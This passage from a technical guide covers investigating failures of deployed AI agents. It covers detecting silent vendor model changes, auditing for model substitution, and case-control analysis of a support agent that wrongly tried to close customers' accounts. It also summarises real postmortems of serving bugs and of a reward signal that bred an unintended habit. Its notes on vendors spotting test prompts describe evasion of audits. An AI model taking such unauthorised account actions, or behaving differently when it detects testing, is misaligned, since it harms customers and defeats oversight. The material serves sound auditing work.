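3. **Replace the tools.** Serve recorded results up to the step before the closure. After that, use a private copy of the accounts database and restore it before every sample. If the agent tries to close the account, log the attempt and return the usual confirmation.
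4. **Check the match.** Run a full replay and compare each request and account record with the original trace. Then replay a random selection of ordinary sessions with the model live, and compare common outcomes with those in real use. Ask a separate copy of the model whether the replays look like tests.
5. **Draw the samples.** Write down the number of samples and the exact starting step, then let the model continue from there. Count every attempt to close the account, and report the count together with what matched and what didn't.

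## Detecting a change in a vendor's model or service

The support company can restore its own harness, memory and database, but it has to send the replayed requests to a model that the vendor runs. If the vendor has changed that model since 3 June, the company's 300 samples come from a different system from the one that closed the account. The company needs to check for changes both between June and the start of the investigation and during sampling.

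### What vendors promise about a version name

The trace records a model name, but the same name doesn't always refer to the same model. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, while an alias is a name that the vendor can redirect to a newer version. The two can look alike. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot even though it has no date, whereas the older name claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the most recent dated version. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promises consistent behaviour from snapshots, and the only snapshot it lists for that model has no date. Google says only that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change", and it moves names such as gemini-flash-latest to each new release after two weeks' notice by email.

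Google's description of preview models doesn't make clear whether they can change under the same name. In the forum thread *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a user reports that the model had begun to score similar audio clips less consistently, even though the user had kept the same settings since April, including a temperature of 0. The user asks Google whether it swapped the model.

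A snapshot also covers only part of the service. Anthropic fixes the weights for each model name, but it may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. If a stable model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers a change to one of these the most likely cause.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine vendors on what outsiders can learn from their documentation and interfaces. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented a name that customers could pin to one snapshot, and only two published a list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. From May 2024, DeepSeek replaced the model behind deepseek-chat several times without changing the name.

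Researchers sometimes suspect that a model has changed even when they request a dated snapshot. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, with gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as the evaluator of an agent. A measure of the evaluator's influence averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation. That seems too strong, since a fault in the experiment's software, such as a parser that no longer read the scores, could also produce eight exact zeros. Saved answers to a few unrelated prompts would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

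### Configuration fingerprints

OpenAI (2023) introduced the system fingerprint as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings. A new fingerprint shows that something in this combination changed, but not which part. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* lists the fingerprint as optional, so some responses may not have one.

Several fingerprints can also be in use at once. In the forum post *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer sent four requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and received one fingerprint three times and another once. Comparing one response from June with one from July would therefore prove very little. The support company should count the fingerprints in all its June traces and compare the mix with today's. It should also save the service tier in each response, because OpenAI may process a request in a different tier from the one the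 customer chose.

### When the vendor retires the model

Retiring a model destroys evidence that an outside investigator can't recreate. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired, and requests to it fail after retirement. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November. A company that had used the model in June but realized only in December that its complaints were connected could not have sampled the model through Anthropic's own interface. Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud service set their own retirement dates, so a model may remain available there for longer, though on different infrastructure. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models public again, but it has given no date.

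OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, or less if safety requires it. However, it lists only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Preview models may get two weeks' notice, and fine-tuned models become unavailable when their base model is shut down. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown, so an investigator should ask about this early.

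A vendor can remove a setting before it retires the model. Anthropic removed temperature from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, so a saved request that sets a temperature returns an error under that version. Investigators should record the interface version as well as the model name.

Once a vendor announces a retirement, the company should sample from the saved states before doing anything that can wait. It should also collect a large set of answers to ordinary prompts.

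### Comparing answers before and after

To check whether the model's output has changed, the company chooses a set of probe prompts and collects several answers to each. Later it sends the same prompts with the same settings and collects the same number of answers. Answers will differ because of sampling, so the company has to test whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution.

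A model can give different answers to the same question even when it hasn't been changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the same version gave a different answer when asked again 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A company that saw 5% of answers change and blamed an update could easily be wrong.

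Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that later researchers have used as a baseline. It measures the distance between the two sets with a quantity named the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y_1, y_2)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_1', y_2')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_1, y_1')]$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two earlier answers to the same prompt, $y_1'$ and $y_2'$ are two later ones, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs. The function $k$ measures similarity by counting the positions where two answers have the same token. The formula adds the similarity among the earlier answers to the similarity among the later ones, then subtracts twice the similarity between the two groups.

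Suppose pairs of earlier answers match at 20 positions on average, pairs of later answers match at 22, and pairs with one earlier and one later answer match at 18. The result is 20 + 22 − (2 × 18) = 6. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about the same and the result would be close to zero.

To judge whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the company shuffles the "earlier" and "later" labels among the answers to each prompt and recalculates the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, it concludes that something changed. When the model hasn't changed, this test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time.

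With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at that false-alarm rate. The altered models carried a watermark or were quantized, meaning their weights were stored with fewer digits to save memory. The test was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) for less than $1 per audit. The endpoints belonged to nine companies and served four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, so the researchers could compare each endpoint with the original. They flagged 11 as different. If all 31 had matched, the test's 1% false-alarm rate would have produced fewer than one flag on average. Some endpoints differed from Meta's weights as much as an entirely different model would.

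The support company's vendor hasn't published the model's weights, so the company can compare the model's current output only with its earlier output. If nobody collected probe answers in June, the company can replay ordinary June sessions instead, but a difference might then come from a fault in the replay rather than a change by the vendor. This is a good reason to start collecting probe answers before anything goes wrong.

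### Tracking token probabilities

Some vendors return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. These log-probabilities contain much more information than the token itself. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in return, and record the log-probabilities of up to 20 candidates. Rounding makes these numbers fluctuate, so the test compares averages:

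$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{a}_i'\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens seen, and $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{a}_i'$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ before and after. Shuffling the labels again shows whether $S$ is larger than expected by chance.

The researchers tested this on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. They measured the chance that a method would score a changed model higher than an unchanged one, which is 0.5 for guessing. That chance was 0.92 for log-probability tracking and 0.67 for Gao and colleagues' test. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with Gao and colleagues' test. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it detected changes less reliably when they were made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the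 weights much less.

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 36 false alarms a month, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared the latest 24 answers with the 24 before them and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

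No one outside the vendors knows how many of those 37 changes were real. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier ones, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. If all were real, the average endpoint changed 0.86 times a year, so a four-week investigation would have about a 6% chance of overlapping with a change. The rate could be quite different for a large vendor's own models.

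The main drawback is that many services don't return log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability and temperature settings when reasoning is on, and GPT-6 Astra can't run with reasoning off.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output. It uses prompts for which two candidates for the first output token are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change in the weights will break the tie. To find such prompts, the researchers send random inputs three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the services they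 tried. The method was about as accurate as those based on log-probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods.

However, this method depends on a temperature near zero, which GPT-6 Astra and the newest Claude models don't accept. A company that uses one of these models may have to compare whole answers instead, which is more expensive and misses more changes.

### Substitution audits and verified inference

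A service may never have run the advertised model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 services that resell access to closed models and audited 24 endpoints from three of them. Some of the endpoints behaved like a different model from the one advertised. A company that buys through a reseller should therefore first find out who runs the model.

Partial substitution is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a dishonest service that saves money by answering a small, random share of requests with a cheaper model. A substitute that handles 1% of requests could cause every observed case of a rare failure.

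An auditor who has the advertised model's weights can run the model locally and calculate how likely it was to produce each answer the vendor returned. This works only for open-weight models, as does the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025).

Legitimate differences in settings can look like model substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that its audit flagged 78% of real substitutions and only 8% of cases where the same model ran at a slightly different temperature. But it also flagged 61% of cases where only the reasoning effort had changed. The audit's estimate of the share of substituted answers better distinguished a different model (0.53) from a different reasoning effort (0.14). An investigator who sees a flag should check the default settings before accusing anyone of swapping the model.

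If the vendor cooperates, an auditor can check individual answers despite numerical noise. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the vendor and the auditor use the same random seed. The auditor feeds the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model, adds the same random numbers, and sees which token the copy would have chosen at each position. More than 98% of tokens match when the vendor is honest, and rounding usually explains the rest. The score for a mismatch depends on how far the vendor's token fell behind the auditor's choice, so a narrow miss counts for little.

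This method detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens, at no extra cost to the vendor. Small changes in temperature were harder to detect when the vendor and auditor used different types of GPU. Cryptographic proofs would give stronger guarantees, but Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a proof for a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days to compute. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* treats rounding errors as a fingerprint of the vendor's hardware and software, which an auditor can compare with what the vendor claims to run.

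A customer of a closed model can't use these methods alone because it has no trusted copy of the model. The vendor has one, and could use the same methods to check its own servers after a customer reports a failure.

### Interpreting the result

If the probes show a clear difference between June and July, the company's new samples come from a changed system, but the change may have nothing to do with account closures. For example, a sensitive test can detect a new type of GPU, which may barely affect how often a rare failure occurs. The company would still have to show that the failure rate changed, and then why.

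A test that finds no difference can also mislead. If a faulty route handles 1% of requests, 100 probes have a 37% chance of missing it entirely, and one odd answer among 100 probably wouldn't trigger an alarm. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount that in 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. If a vendor keeps sending the same customer to the same servers, probes from a test account may never reach the ones that failed.

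Probes should therefore resemble the failed requests as closely as possible, with the same account, region, length and tools. A one-letter probe can detect a change, but it can't show that an agent now calls the wrong tool. Tool calls deserve particular attention in an agent. Karvonen and colleagues report that some companies hosting the open-weight model Kimi K2 reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version on rough measures of tool calling.

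Realistic probes are also harder for a vendor to recognise. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest vendor could identify test prompts and answer only those with the advertised model. Ordinary restrictions can also block probes. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which prevented one-token probes by that route. Investigators should read the contract before they start, because Abraham and Bucknall found terms that restrict or may discourage outside testing at six of the nine vendors.

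### Interleaving probes with resamples

A vendor can change the service during an investigation. If the company investigating drew 150 samples on Monday and 150 on Friday, and the service changed on Wednesday, the failure rate would combine results from two different systems. The company can detect such a change by alternating samples from the saved state with probes.

In the support case, the company could divide its 300 samples into 30 blocks of ten and send ten fixed probe prompts, once each, after every block. It would save the time, fingerprint and settings of every response. It would spread the blocks over the whole period, including busy and quiet hours, so that ordinary variation in load affects samples and probes alike. It could then compare the 150 probe answers from the first 15 blocks with the 150 from the last 15.

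The company can also look for drift in the samples themselves, but the failures alone are too few to help much. If ten of the 12 attempted closures came in the first half, that would be only weak evidence of a change, because a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A common outcome is more informative. If the agent offered a later due date in 80% of the first 150 samples and 65% of the last 150, a gap that large would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand.

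The company should set the alarm rule and the number of samples before it starts sampling. If an alarm comes after block 18, the company should report the first 180 samples and the remaining 120 separately.

A company can also check its own harness by sending the same probes to an open-weight model on a server that nobody updates. If that model's answers shift at the same time as the vendor's, the cause is probably in the harness.

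### What only the vendor can settle

Probes produce statistical evidence about a service as a whole, but the investigator usually wants to know what happened to one particular request. Answering that requires the vendor to look up the request number in its records.

| Question for the vendor | Why the company can't answer it |
|---|---|
| Which weights and serving software handled this request? | The model name doesn't cover the software, and a fingerprint doesn't list its parts |
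| Which route did it take, and did other requests on that route fail? | None of the nine vendors that Abraham and Bucknall studied discloses the route in its responses |
| Did a hidden prompt, a safety classifier or an experiment affect it? | These operate outside the text that the company can log |
| What has changed since then, and when? | Probes can suggest a date but not identify the change |
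| Can the vendor still run the original version? | A retired model may survive in storage after customers lose access |

The vendor's answers will be hard to check. Abraham and Bucknall found no vendor that published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one its safety documents describe. The investigator should therefore record each answer as a dated statement from the vendor, and note whether the vendor examined the specific request or only described how the service normally works.

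## Tracing a cluster of cases to its source

A vendor may look up all 40 of the support company's request numbers and find nothing wrong. The company would then have a line list and a working replay but no explanation. It could pick a possible cause and test it, but each test takes several hundred samples, and a session has hundreds of features that might have mattered. It's much less work to first look for what the cases have in common that ordinary sessions lack, because that requires only saved records.

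### Sorting by time, place and person

Epidemiologists begin by describing the cases. The CDC defines descriptive epidemiology as covering when each event happened, to the hour if necessary, where it happened, and the characteristics of the people affected, including their behaviour and surroundings. For an AI system, the place may be a server, a region or a product. Personal characteristics correspond most closely to whatever differs between users, such as their language, account type or chosen settings. Each case record also needs the model and harness versions, whichever category they fall under.

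To examine timing, investigators draw an epidemic curve, a chart of cases by the hour or day they happened, and mark every deployment on the same axis. Suppose the support company's first known wrongful closure was at 10:12 on 3 June, and its change log shows that staff rebuilt the help centre's search index at 09:30 that morning. The 42-minute gap is fairly weak evidence that the rebuild caused the failure. The company had 40 cases from 3 to 14 June, or about 3.3 a day. At that rate, a fault has a 5% chance of producing no case in its first 22 hours, so this one could have begun at any time after about noon on 2 June. Every change in that window is a possible cause. For a failure that happens on average once every three days, the window would be nine days long.

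The curve also needs a denominator. Suppose version 4.1 of the agent ran from 1 to 7 June and had 17 cases, all on or after 3 June, and version 4.2 ran from 8 to 14 June and had 23. With about 5,000 requests for more time in each week, the full-week rates are 3.4 and 4.6 per thousand. Counting only from 3 June, version 4.1 handled about 3,600 such requests, and its rate was 4.7 per thousand, about the same as version 4.2's. The upgrade is a poor explanation because the failures began while version 4.1 was running and were about as frequent after the upgrade.

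A small number of cases can also cluster by chance. If 40 cases fall at random on 20 equally busy servers, the average is two per server, but the chance that at least one server has five or more is better than even. An engineer who investigates that server will probably find nothing wrong with it.

### Tracing food and tracing an answer

Once food investigators have identified a suspect food, they trace it to its origin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2001) divides this work into two steps. Investigators first conduct a traceback, using interviews and records to establish who produced and distributed the food. They then conduct a source investigation, inspecting the farms, processors or warehouses they identified to find out how the food became contaminated.

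Investigators identify the source of an outbreak by finding where the supply chains from different clusters meet. In an outbreak of *Salmonella* Newport, patients had trouble remembering an ingredient as ordinary as onions. FDA found that all nine clusters within the outbreak involved places that had served red onions, and invoices from restaurants and other businesses led to a single grower. One restaurant's invoice would have been weak evidence, because every restaurant that serves onions has a supplier. The work can be slow. Investigators once followed tuna from four restaurants through 45 suppliers before they found the source, according to Food Safety Magazine, and one supplier with poor records can stop a trace.

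Tracing can also help identify which food caused an outbreak. *Product Tracing in Epidemiologic Investigations* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2003 outbreak in which restaurant cheese, lettuce and tomatoes all appeared linked to illness. People often eat the three together, so asking patients what they ate couldn't separate them. "Tomatoes" was also too broad a category, because most tomatoes were harmless. Roma tomatoes stood out only after investigators asked the restaurants' managers which varieties they had served, and supply records then led to one packer.

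An AI agent's answer also has a supply chain. The customer's message and any retrieved documents are close to the answer, the harness and the vendor's servers are further back, and the training that produced the model is further back still. That training includes fine-tuning, which is extra training on selected examples, and often reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs with a reward signal and makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

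| Link in the chain | What the cases would share if the fault is there | Records to follow |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Similar wording, language or attachments | The saved requests |
| Retrieved document | The same document, in the same edition | The search log and the inserted text |
| Tool | The same tool, version or error | Tool calls and results |
| Harness | The same release or setting, or the same treatment of long sessions | The release log and the full requests |
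| Serving system | The same server pool, hardware or hours, across unrelated customers | The vendor's request records |
| Fine-tuning | One tuned model, while its base model is unaffected | The fine-tuning examples |
| Reward | A habit that grows during reinforcement learning | The scores given to training outputs |
| Training data | Several models trained on the same material | Searches of that material |

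The support company can follow the first four links itself, except where another firm runs the tool. It depends on its vendor for the rest.

The symptom alone seldom identifies the source of a failure. *Ekka* (2026) examines 70 silent errors in software that serves language models. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of the issues, was text that looked fine but scored worse on standard tests. A user would find it hard to tell such text from the output of a badly trained model, yet the causes were in the serving software. Of these causes, 24.5% were in the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chips.

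Smith and colleagues advise investigators to prioritise exposures that are well documented, that probably caused the illness, and that come from patients who are far apart or share something specific, such as a restaurant. The support company could start with five sessions from different regions, days and versions. If all five lead back to the same document, that is more informative than the same result from five sessions on one afternoon.

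### The case-control comparison

Suppose someone reads the traces and notices that the agent often consulted a billing article with an old rule to close a customer's account if they can't pay by the due date. The help centre had replaced the article a year earlier. The search log, which the company keeps separately from the traces, shows that the agent retrieved the outdated article in 30 of the 40 cases.

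That would not be evidence against the article if the agent retrieved it in three-quarters of all such sessions, so the company needs to know how often the agent retrieves it when nothing goes wrong. It can find out with a case-control study, which here compares the cases with a sample of sessions that lack the failure. The company checks 160 comparison sessions and finds the article in 16.

| | Outdated article retrieved | Not retrieved |
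|---|---|---|
| Cases | 30 | 10 |
| Comparison runs | 16 | 144 |

Among the cases, the odds that the agent had retrieved the article are 30 to 10. Among the comparison runs, they are 16 to 144. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{30/10}{16/144} = \frac{30 \times 144}{10 \times 16} = 27$$

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association. The usual 95% interval is calculated on a logarithmic scale from the four counts:

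$$\ln(27) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{30}+\tfrac{1}{10}+\tfrac{1}{16}+\tfrac{1}{144}}$$

Converted back, the interval runs from 11 to 65. It is wide because only ten cases lack the article, but even its lower end is far above 1.

To calculate the risk itself, which the odds ratio doesn't give, the company needs the number of sessions from which it drew the comparison runs, about 8,600 requests for more time between 3 and 14 June. If a tenth of the ordinary sessions used the article, the agent tried to close the account in about 3.4% of sessions with the article and 0.13% of those without it. The risk is therefore 26 times as high with the article. This is close to the odds ratio, as it always is when the failure is rare. If the article is responsible for the whole difference, removing it would have prevented about 29 of the 40 cases.

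The same comparison can weaken other suspicions. The saved note about a customer "thinking of leaving" looked important in the first rows of the line list, where it appeared in three of the four sessions with a known answer. Suppose the full count finds the note in 22 of 40 cases and 80 of 160 comparison runs. The odds ratio would be 1.2, with an interval from 0.6 to 2.5. Customers who ask for more time often have such a note, whether or not the agent mistreats them.

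As with the tomatoes, a vaguely defined exposure can hide the association. If the company had asked only whether the agent retrieved any billing article, it might have counted 36 of 40 cases and 120 of 160 comparison runs as exposed, giving an odds ratio of 3.0 and an interval that starts at about 1. The search log has to record each article's edition as well as its title.

### Choosing the comparison runs

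A comparison run should be one that would have gone on the line list if it had failed. It has to meet every part of the case definition except the outcome, so it comes from a customer with an open account who asked the live agent for more time. The company should draw these sessions at random from the days when the failure was occurring, without looking at which documents the agent retrieved. Someone then has to read them to check that none is a case the classifier missed.

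Drawing controls from all sessions would be a serious mistake. Most customers don't ask about late payment, so the agent has no reason to open an article on it. If the article appeared in 2,000 of the 200,000 sessions, the odds ratio would be about 300, but most of that association would be due to the subject of the conversation rather than the danger of the article.

Comparison runs can also be too similar to the cases. If the company picked sessions in which the search had returned the same list of documents, nearly all would contain the article, and the association would disappear. Both groups need the same scrutiny, because a team that reads failed sessions line by line and skims the others will find more of any feature it looks for in the failures.

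Four comparison runs per case is a common choice because the benefit of adding more soon shrinks. When an exposure has no effect, one run per case gives half the statistical information that an unlimited number would give, four give 80%, and ten give 91%. For facts that software can extract from every trace, the company may as well use all eligible sessions, but sampling saves work when a person has to read each session.

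A search through hundreds of features will also turn up false leads. If the company compares 200 harmless features, about ten will have 95% intervals that exclude 1. An odds ratio of 27 with this interval would remain significant after correcting for thousands of comparisons. An odds ratio of 2.5 whose interval barely excludes 1 would not, and the company should check it against cases it hasn't used yet. The order of events can also rule out a lead, since an article the agent opened only after trying to close the account can't have caused the attempt.

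### When the region is the real cause

A suspected cause can be strongly associated with a failure only because it occurs alongside the real cause. Epidemiologists call this confounding. Suppose the help centre served the outdated article only in the company's northern region, where a faulty import had also marked some customers' accounts as inactive. If the import caused the closures, most cases would come from the north and would therefore include the outdated article, even if the agent ignored it.

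The company can check this by comparing sessions within the north. Here are two sets of invented figures for that region. The remaining cases and comparison runs come from the south, where nobody received the article. In both versions, combining the two regions gives the original totals and odds ratio of 27.

| Within the northern region | Cases with / without the article | Comparison runs with / without the article | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
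|---|---|---|---|
| Region accounts for the link | 30 / 4 | 16 / 2 | 0.9 (0.2 to 5.7) |
| Article still looks responsible | 30 / 2 | 16 / 24 | 22.5 (4.7 to 108) |

With the figures in the upper row, northern cases were no more likely than other northern sessions to include the article, so the region explains the original result. But only two northern comparison runs lacked the article, and the interval is wide enough that the article could still matter. The company should read more northern sessions that lack the article. With the figures in the lower row, the article remains a strong candidate for the cause.

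If every northern session retrieved the old article, no number of saved records could separate the article's effect from the region's. The company would have to replay northern sessions with the current article in place of the old one.

The company can also choose comparison runs from the same regions as the cases, in the same proportions, and compare the two groups within each region. This removes confounding by region but makes it impossible to study region as a cause, so the company should match only on features it doesn't suspect of causing the failures. It also can't match on a confounder that nobody has thought of, such as a trial of new software that the vendor ran only in the north.

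### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

Real clusters may have several causes at once. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), Anthropic's account of what happened, attributes the complaints to three faults in its infrastructure. (The Claude Code complaints of April 2026 had different causes.)

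| Fault | Began | Models | What happened | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Some requests went to servers set up for a much longer context | Fixed from 4 September; complete on 18 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and obvious syntax errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
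| Token-selection fault | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | The software sometimes discarded the most likely token | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September |

At first, the routing error sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a one-million-token context. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more ordinary requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

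An epidemic curve of the complaints would have pointed to 29 August, but the fault was already more than three weeks old. The change made that day exposed more people to it. Reversing that change would probably have brought the rate back down to about 0.8% without fixing the error. A deployment that coincides with a rise in cases may have spread an existing fault rather than created a new one.

Routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request went to a wrong server, follow-ups in the same exchange usually went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one misrouted message. Someone who tried again in the same conversation was likely to get another bad answer, while a colleague who pasted the prompt into a new conversation would probably get a good one, so their reports could conflict even though both were true.

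The platform a request went through mattered even more. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, about a ninetieth of the peak on Anthropic's own service. On Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000, so an investigator testing there would have needed about 750,000 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Neither of the other faults affected these outside platforms. A table of complaints by platform would therefore have been strong evidence that the cause lay in Anthropic's own servers rather than the model's weights, though it couldn't have separated the three faults.

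Sorting the reports by symptom could have separated at least one of the three bugs from the others. The CDC warns that a cluster may be several unrelated diseases that resemble one another. Thai script in an English answer is distinctive enough for its own case definition, and the cases that met it would have had their own set of affected models and dates. Anthropic instead saw "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause", as quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

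### A fault that changed when engineers looked at it

The token-selection fault was the hardest to trace. Claude's software draws each token from only the most likely candidates, enough to cover 99% or 99.9% of the probability. Google's TPU chips each hold part of the token list, so sorting it takes time. Anthropic used a faster, approximate routine called top-k that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens.

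In December 2024, Anthropic engineers noticed that their TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature 0. The model calculated probabilities in 16-bit format, but Google's compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, ran some steps in 32-bit, so different steps could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which seemed no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been masking a deeper bug in the approximate routine, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

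The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. It wrote a short program that triggered the underlying bug on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors, and sent the program to Google's compiler team. Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k routine, which was slightly slower.

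Compiler bugs of this kind have also occurred outside Anthropic. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026), about the same compiler, lists a small-batch top-k bug as an example of a silent error. In another case, automated daily tests flagged a numerical error a few days before a customer reported that its evaluation scores had fallen by a factor of 100. Tests that compare the compiler's arithmetic with known answers check for the fault directly, rather than through its effect on a model's text.

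### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and small trial releases. Its evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A stray character in the middle of an answer may not make the final result wrong.

The small share of misrouted requests must have made the problem harder to detect. Suppose misrouted requests were ten percentage points less likely to get a correct answer. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall score would fall by 0.08 points. Even in the worst hour it would fall by only 1.6 points, which is about the standard error of a score on 1,000 questions. An evaluation that bypassed the public routing system wouldn't have detected even that drop. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems and to develop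 evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones.

The company also lacked a good way to connect complaints with recent changes. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately link them to that day's routing change, which looked routine. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that might have helped, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback (Willison, 2025). If a vendor has such rules, its line list will depend heavily on who chooses to complain.

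Anthropic's explanation developed over several public updates. On 9 September, the company's *Model output quality* (2025) listed two separate bugs, one affecting Sonnet 4 and the other affecting Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, and mentioned continuing reports about Opus 4.1. Three days later, the company added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second bug. It published the full account of three faults on 17 September. If the investigators had stopped after finding one real bug, they would have explained many complaints but not the others.

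All of this comes from Anthropic, which gives no failure rate for the output corruption or the token-selection fault, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the complaints. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, criticised the remedy because the published test for the compiler bug only printed its results, when a proper unit test would check them automatically, and because Anthropic's plans relied mainly on more evaluations. The objection seems fair, since the evaluations had already missed a fault that a direct test of token selection might have caught.

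### OpenAI's goblins

All three of Anthropic's faults lay in the serving system. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a mostly harmless habit back to training. Beginning with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when it looked into complaints that GPT-5.1 was too familiar with users. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins in the model's responses asked colleagues to include the word in a check of its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't look especially alarming at the time, and OpenAI began investigating in earnest only after GPT-5.4 produced a bigger one.

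Sorting by user setting gave the first connection to a cause. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, and the one named "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The other 97.5% of responses had the remaining 33.3%. Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives the rate ratio:

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

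Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. OpenAI knew the total number of responses in each group, so it didn't need to sample comparison runs.

A ratio of 78 still doesn't identify the cause. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might be enough to make it mention goblins occasionally. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games, which would confound the comparison by subject. Neither possibility explains very well why mentions kept rising from one model to the next.

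OpenAI then examined the reward signals. It used Codex to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. Matching the outputs by task removes confounding by subject. The signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If the words had no effect on the reward, the figure should have been around half. This result supplies a mechanism, but outsiders can't calculate how strong the evidence is because OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were or how large the typical advantage was.

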